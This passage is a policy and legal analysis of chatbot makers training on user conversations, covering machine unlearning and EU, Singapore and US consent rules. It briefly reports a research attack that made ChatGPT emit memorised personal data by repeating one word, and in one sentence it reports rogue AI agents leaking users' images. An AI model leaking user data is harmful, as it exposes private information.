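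Personal details are common even in requests that seem impersonal. In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues found personally identifiable information in 48% of the translation requests and 16% of the code-editing requests they examined from WildChat. Someone who asks for a translation of an email typically pastes in the sender's and recipient's names.

Google acknowledges that it processes personal data users give Gemini about other people. It tells users to check with people before recording them or giving Gemini their face or voice. This leaves users to ask for permission, and few tenants would ask a landlord before complaining about them to Gemini.

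On Meta's services, other people can make a person's data available to the company. In its objection form, Meta says it doesn't train on private messages with friends and family unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI, so one member of a group can decide for everyone in it. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that Facebook also records what other people tell Meta's AI about a user. PolitiFact points out that people without accounts can enter the training data through public photos and captions. Meta's smart glasses can also capture passers-by. *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'* (Bell, 2026) reported in September that wearers could now opt out of training on what the glasses record. The people in view can't make that choice themselves.

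OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub say that they filter or reduce personal information before training. Software can remove a phone number fairly reliably, but disguising a story whose details identify someone, such as a village's only dentist suing a tenant over faded paint, is much harder.

The South Korean company Scatter Lab ran an app called Science of Love, where people uploaded private KakaoTalk messages to learn how their partners felt about them. The company used these messages to build Lee Luda, a chatbot it released in December 2020. Users soon reported that Luda's replies contained real people's names and addresses. South Korea's privacy regulator found that the company had used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 app users without removing such details. Only the app's users had accepted its privacy policy, although the conversations also included their partners' messages.

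Luda was especially likely to leak real messages because it took many of its replies from a store of them. A modern chatbot generates its text, so it would usually have to memorise a message to leak it.

### What opting out leaves behind

Training on a conversation makes small changes to the model's weights, and each later step starts from the changed weights. The model doesn't store the conversation as a file that someone can delete. Subtracting the conversation's changes afterwards would not give the model that training would have produced without it, because all the later changes would have been slightly different too. The sure way to remove its influence is to go back to a version from before the conversation was used and repeat the training without it.

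Companies offer to stop using people's data, but they don't offer to undo the training they have already done with it. GitHub stops collecting and using a person's data for training from the date they opt out. OpenAI applies an opt-out to new conversations. Anthropic says it won't use a deleted conversation for future training. This keeps the conversation out of later models unless Anthropic trains them on outputs from an earlier model that was trained on it.

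Researchers have looked for ways to make models forget that require less computation. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues, in *Machine Unlearning* (2021), proposed dividing the data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one model. This doesn't suit a large chatbot, which works well partly because a single model learns from all the data. Other methods adjust the finished model until it no longer produces the unwanted information, but the information may still be there. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several such methods in *Does Your LLM Truly Unlearn?* (2024) and found that the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. The figure rose to 83% after the researchers stored the models' weights less precisely, a routine way to make models cheaper to run.

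For most conversations the remaining influence is tiny, and nobody could recover the tenant's story from it. But models do memorise some text word for word, especially text that appears many times in the data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it sometimes produced passages from its training data, including people's contact details. The researchers spent about $200 and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages. Their experiment shows that a model can have memorised text that ordinary use doesn't reveal. It doesn't show that ChatGPT would repeat another user's conversation, because the researchers identified the passages by matching them to text from the public web.

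Data can also leak without memorisation. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reported one such incident in September. A company that extends its retention of conversations for training from 30 days to five years has more data that could leak.

Because training is hard to reverse, the time between a conversation and its use in training matters. A company that updates its model every few hours, as Cursor does, could train on a conversation before the user had found the opt-out setting. If the company waited 30 days and showed users which conversations it planned to use, the tenant could remove Monday's conversation before it affected the model.

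## What the law accepts as consent to training

European Union law does not treat silence as consent. Companies can still lawfully train on users' data in some cases, because consent is only one of the grounds the law accepts. Singapore law allows silence to count as consent if a company meets certain conditions. The United States has no general federal rule on consent to training, and its regulators have mostly acted against companies that misled their users.

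### Why an untouched box is not consent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to almost any use of information about an identifiable person, including training a model on it. Article 4(11) defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or "a clear affirmative action". Under Recital 32, part of the law's explanatory introduction, silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity don't count as consent. Under Article 7, the company must be able to prove that the person consented, and the person can withdraw consent at any time. The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, explains that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal doesn't make the earlier use unlawful.

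According to JD Supra's *Chapter 8*, part of a legal guide to the GDPR, people who say nothing when given a chance to object have not consented. This is stricter than Simmons's account, which counts the silence of Chairman Jones's board members as consent.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, explained the reason for this strictness in *Planet49* (2019). Planet49 ran online promotional games. Its sign-up page included a pre-ticked box agreeing to cookies, which collected information for advertising its partners' products (SCL, *Storing cookies requires internet users' active consent, rules CJEU*, 2019). People who didn't want the cookies had to untick the box. A German consumer organisation took the company to court, and the judges held that consent requires active behaviour. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2019), they reasoned that nobody can objectively tell whether a person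 who left the box ticked had consented, because that person may not have read the message.

This argument is about evidence, much like the argument against reading silence as approval. But the Court set a fixed rule instead of relying on an estimate, so a company can't justify a pre-ticked box with a survey showing that most users would have agreed. For the same reason, a training switch that is already on when the user first sees it can't establish consent in the EU.

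A thumbs-down is at least an action, but consent must also be specific and informed. A thumbs-down could therefore count as consent only if the user knew that it also meant agreeing to training. Even then, a regulator might doubt that the consent was freely given if the user had no other way to rate the answer.

### Training without consent

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six grounds for using personal data. Besides consent, the most important for AI training is legitimate interests, which lets a company use data for its own purposes unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explained how this ground applies to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The law doesn't rank consent above the other grounds, but a company that relies on legitimate interests must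 pass a three-part test.

To rely on legitimate interests, a developer needs an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. One example from the EDPB is developing a chatbot to assist users, so chatbot makers will usually meet this requirement. Keeping conversations in case they prove useful would probably be too speculative.

Using the personal data must also be necessary for that purpose. If a company could achieve the same result with a model that didn't use personal data, or in some other less intrusive way, it fails this test. A large service might therefore have to rely on users who opt in, since even a low opt-in rate would give it plenty of conversations.

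The answer may depend on how well the alternative has to work. The EDPB compares alternatives that would achieve the purpose "just as effectively". Volunteers' conversations might not meet that standard if volunteers have unusual problems. But in a footnote, the EDPB quotes an adviser to the Court of Justice who thought, in an older case about a register of foreign residents, that an alternative only had to work adequately. By that standard, a very large service would find it hard to show that it needed everyone else's conversations too.

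The last part, a balancing test, weighs the company's interest against those of the people in the data. Regulators look at how private the information is, how much of it the company uses and what could happen to people as a result. Benefits to those people count in the company's favour. Regulators give particular weight to what people could reasonably expect, and a line about training in a privacy policy isn't enough to establish that they could expect it. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice accepted that improving a product could be a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could override users' interests when the company used so much data in ways they couldn't reasonably expect.

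Some data have extra protection. Article 9 generally forbids companies from using information about health, religion or sexual orientation without explicit consent or another specific exception. If the tenant had told the chatbot that damp in the flat was making their asthma worse, Monday's conversation would contain health data.

### Two kinds of opt-out

Someone whose data a company uses on the basis of legitimate interests can object under Article 21 of the GDPR. They must base the objection on their particular situation, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override their interests. Because this right is conditional, the EDPB suggests an unconditional opt-out, available before training starts, as an additional safeguard. It also suggests waiting a reasonable time between collecting the data and training on them, so that people can use their rights.

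What a switch on a settings page means legally therefore depends on the company's basis for training. If the company relies on consent, the switch must start off, and turning it on records the user's agreement. If it relies on legitimate interests, the switch can start on, but leaving it on doesn't mean the user has agreed. The company is claiming that it may train on the conversation without agreement unless the user turns the switch off.

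If a regulator decides that training on conversations about legal disputes fails the balancing test, the company can't defend it by pointing out that only 2% of users turned the switch off, because the other 98% never gave permission. Offering the switch may help the company pass the test, since it gives people more control over their data. But its low use adds very little, because many users may not have known it existed.

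The tenant's landlord has the same right to object, but would first have to find out about the conversation. The EDPB considers a person's relationship with the chatbot maker relevant to what they can expect, and the landlord has no such relationship. A setting in the tenant's account can hardly help justify using the landlord's data.

### Meta's victory in Cologne

A German court applied the three-part test to Meta in May 2025. Meta had planned to start training on European users' public Facebook and Instagram posts in June 2024, but postponed this after feedback from regulators. According to Freshfields (2025), it then worked with the Irish regulator, which supervises Meta in the EU, and added a right to object and measures to make people harder to identify. In April 2025 it announced that training would start on 27 May. According to the judgment, published by the consumer organisation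 Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the plan covered adults' public posts and their interactions with Meta's AI, called "flywheel" data in the judgment.

Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order to block Meta's AI training. It argued that Meta's commercial interest didn't justify using the data, that health data required explicit consent, and that Meta was unlawfully combining data from different services. The court rejected the application on 23 May, four days before the training was due to start.

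According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the court found that Meta had a clear and genuine interest in developing a chatbot, and that it had considered alternatives such as synthetic data (data generated by a computer) and credibly shown that they were less suitable. In the balancing test, the court gave weight to the facts that Meta removed direct identifiers such as names and phone numbers, that people could object before training began, and that the posts were already public, so it would matter less if the model later repeated them.

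The court also thought that users could expect Meta to train on anything they posted from 26 June 2024, when Facebook told them about its plans. This is a reasonable argument for later posts, but it doesn't apply to somebody who wrote about an illness in 2012. The court still let Meta use the older posts, leaving it to the people who wrote them to object.

In *Meta AI* (2025), the privacy group noyb objected that Meta was taking decades of data without consent. Its founder, Max Schrems, pointed out that an urgent order requires much stronger proof than an ordinary case, so Meta could still lose in full proceedings. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, the court was also likely to be criticised for favouring Meta even though the posts could include sensitive information and data about children. Limiting the training to adults' accounts doesn't exclude data about children, because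 parents post about them.

Regulators also disagreed. While the Irish regulator was letting Meta go ahead, Hamburg's had started an urgent procedure to make the Irish regulator intervene. Hamburg decided not to pursue the procedure after the ruling, according to Moos's slides in *Update Datenschutz* (2025). The court had made only a summary assessment, but training began the following week, which made the result hard to reverse for Meta's users.

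### Are private conversations different?

The Cologne ruling gives chatbot makers limited support. The court's point about public data doesn't apply to a conversation that only the tenant and the company can see. A model that repeated the tenant's story would reveal something that strangers could not already have found on Facebook. Meta's plan included conversations with its AI, so the court in effect allowed some training of this kind, but its reasons, as Taylor Wessing reports them, are mostly about posts.

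More helpfully for chatbot makers, the court suggested that a company may need to explain less when it trains on data to improve the product that collected it, because users are more likely to expect this. A chatbot that learns from its own conversations fits that description better than a social network whose posts go into a separate AI product. Still, someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel may expect the company to fix a bad answer but not to train on the details of the quarrel.

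Some ways of collecting implicit feedback also require consent. Planet49 was about a separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, which generally requires consent for storing or reading information on someone's device. If a company used software on the tenant's computer to record mouse movements, as in the study of mouse and gaze data, it would probably need consent for the recording, unless the recording was strictly necessary for the service. Passing the legitimate-interests test for the training wouldn't replace that consent.

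### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon write the legitimate-interests route into the GDPR itself. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. A new Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The proposed safeguards include more transparency and an unconditional right to object, according to a document from the Council of the EU.

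The EU's data protection bodies responded in February 2026 that the article was unnecessary. If lawmakers kept it, the bodies wanted clearer rules on the balancing test and the right to object, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. In April the member states were drafting a position that left the article out, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported. But on 21 October they agreed on a negotiating position that includes a version of the article, now called Article 88bis.

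People disagree about what this version would do. In *AI* (2026), noyb argues that it would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful, including data about people who have never used the company's products. In *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), Cornelißen reads it as still requiring companies to weigh their interests against those of the people affected, because the legal ground that the new article refers to includes this balancing test.

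Cornelißen's reading seems closer to the text, but noyb's concern is reasonable. A regulator deciding whether a company's interest in training outweighs a user's privacy may be influenced by an article saying that AI training can rest on that interest. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) similarly warned that the Commission's version could create a presumption that training is lawful and make the right to object ineffective.

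For people who want to refuse, the details of the right to object may matter more. The Commission would have let them object without giving a reason. According to noyb, the member states' version refers only to the existing right, which depends on the person's situation. Cornelißen adds that this right would apply to AI whatever legal ground the company used, including in some cases it doesn't cover now. But the tenant might have to explain why their circumstances justify an objection, and the company could dispute that.

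Under the member states' position, companies also could not deliberately collect sensitive information for training, and they would have to delete any they found in the data. If deletion was technically impossible, they would have to keep the information out of the model's answers and away from other companies. The tenant's remark about asthma might then remain in the data without making the training unlawful.

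None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament should agree on its position in February 2027, and that the institutions will then negotiate a final text. In October, Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described the groups in Parliament as still far from agreement.

### Deemed consent in Singapore

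Since February 2021, silence can count as consent under a rule in Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act called deemed consent by notification. Before using data for a new purpose, a company must assess whether this is likely to have an adverse effect on the person, and take reasonable measures to reduce any risk it finds. It must also take reasonable steps to tell the person what it intends to do and why, and give them a reasonable period and a reasonable way to refuse. If the person doesn't refuse within that period, the law treats them as having consented, though they can still withdraw later.

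Singapore's rule resembles Chairman Jones's meeting more than anything in EU law does. A chatbot company could email its users in Singapore, say that it will start training on their conversations in 30 days and include a button to refuse. The main difference is that Jones's board members had to know about the question, while the company only has to take reasonable steps to tell people. A user could therefore be deemed to have consented without learning of the request if the email went to their spam folder.

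Some of the people who say nothing will not have seen the notice, and Singapore compensates for this by limiting what silence can authorise. A company can't treat silence as consent to direct marketing messages, or to a use of data that is still likely to have an adverse effect after precautions. Before training on the tenant's conversation, the company would have to consider whether training could expose the dispute and whether removing names would be enough to prevent that. Simmons's conditions contain no such limit, because people can knowingly agree to something that may harm them.

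The same Singapore law lets companies use personal data to improve their products without any consent, even deemed consent, if they need the data in identifiable form and a reasonable person would consider the use appropriate. The regulator confirmed in 2024 guidelines on AI recommendation and decision systems that companies can use this exception when developing such systems. A chatbot maker might argue that the exception covers chatbots too, in which case the company wouldn't need to treat users' silence as consent.

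### Misleading users in the United States

US federal law has no equivalent of the GDPR. The main general rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that says clearly from the start that it trains on conversations is fairly safe under this rule, even if its users haven't meaningfully agreed. It is at greater risk if it breaks its promises.

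In February 2024, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned that it could be unfair or deceptive for a company to start using people's data for AI training and to tell them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms or privacy policy. A retroactive change can affect people who shared information under a policy that ruled out training, and by the time they read the new policy, it is too late to withhold that information. Companies can reduce this problem by applying new terms only to later conversations, as Anthropic largely did in 2025.

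The FTC's case against Everalbum, settled in 2021, shows the risk of training on users' data without a clear basis. Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app that could group pictures by the faces in them. According to the FTC, the company said it wouldn't apply face recognition unless users turned it on. From May 2018, it gave that choice to users in Illinois, Texas, Washington state and the EU. For everyone else, the feature was on automatically until April 2019, and they could not turn it off.

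The FTC also alleged that Everalbum had combined millions of faces from users' photos with public images to develop face recognition technology, some of which it sold to businesses. It had also kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Under the settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and the face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. It also had to get express consent before using people's biometric information from such apps to develop face recognition.

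A person's influence on a trained model is very hard to remove, and deleting the models avoided that problem. But deletion is a severe remedy, and a regulator might hesitate to demand it from a company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users. The case also ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether training on the photos would have been unlawful if Everalbum had made no promises.

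Everalbum treated users differently depending on where they lived, and state laws still vary. Illinois requires companies to get written permission before collecting scans of people's faces. Virginia requires consent, defined as a clear affirmative act, before a company uses personal data for a purpose incompatible with those it disclosed. If the company disclosed training from the beginning, this rule may not require it to ask. Since July 2026, Connecticut has required companies covered by its privacy law to state in their privacy notices whether they use personal data to train large language models. This requirement does not treat users' silence as either consent or refusal.

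### What must happen before a company acts on silence

The table compares what each system requires before a company can train on the conversations of a user who has never objected.

| System | Does silence count as consent? | What the company must do first | Effect of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, relying on consent | No | Get the user's active agreement | No training; users who agreed can withdraw later |
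| EU, relying on legitimate interests | No, but the company doesn't need consent | Inform the user and pass the three-part test | Training on the user's data must stop, unless the company has compelling grounds |
| Singapore, deemed consent by notification | Yes | Assess the risks, notify the user and allow a reasonable time to refuse | No deemed consent |
| US federal law | No general rule | Describe its practices honestly and avoid quiet, retroactive changes | Depends on the company's promises and state law |

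The EU has the strictest definition of consent, but this doesn't necessarily give silent users the most protection. A chatbot maker that passes the legitimate-interests test can train on the tenant's conversation without asking the tenant for consent. In Singapore, a company that relies on deemed consent must at least try to ask the user and give them time to respond.

The systems also differ in who has the burden of proof. An EU company must be able to show that training on these conversations is necessary and that its interests aren't outweighed by those of its users, even if nobody complains. A company in Singapore must be able to show that it assessed the risks and took reasonable steps to notify people. In the United States, the FTC or a state usually has to show that the company did something wrong, which is difficult if the company accurately described its training in a policy that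 few people read.
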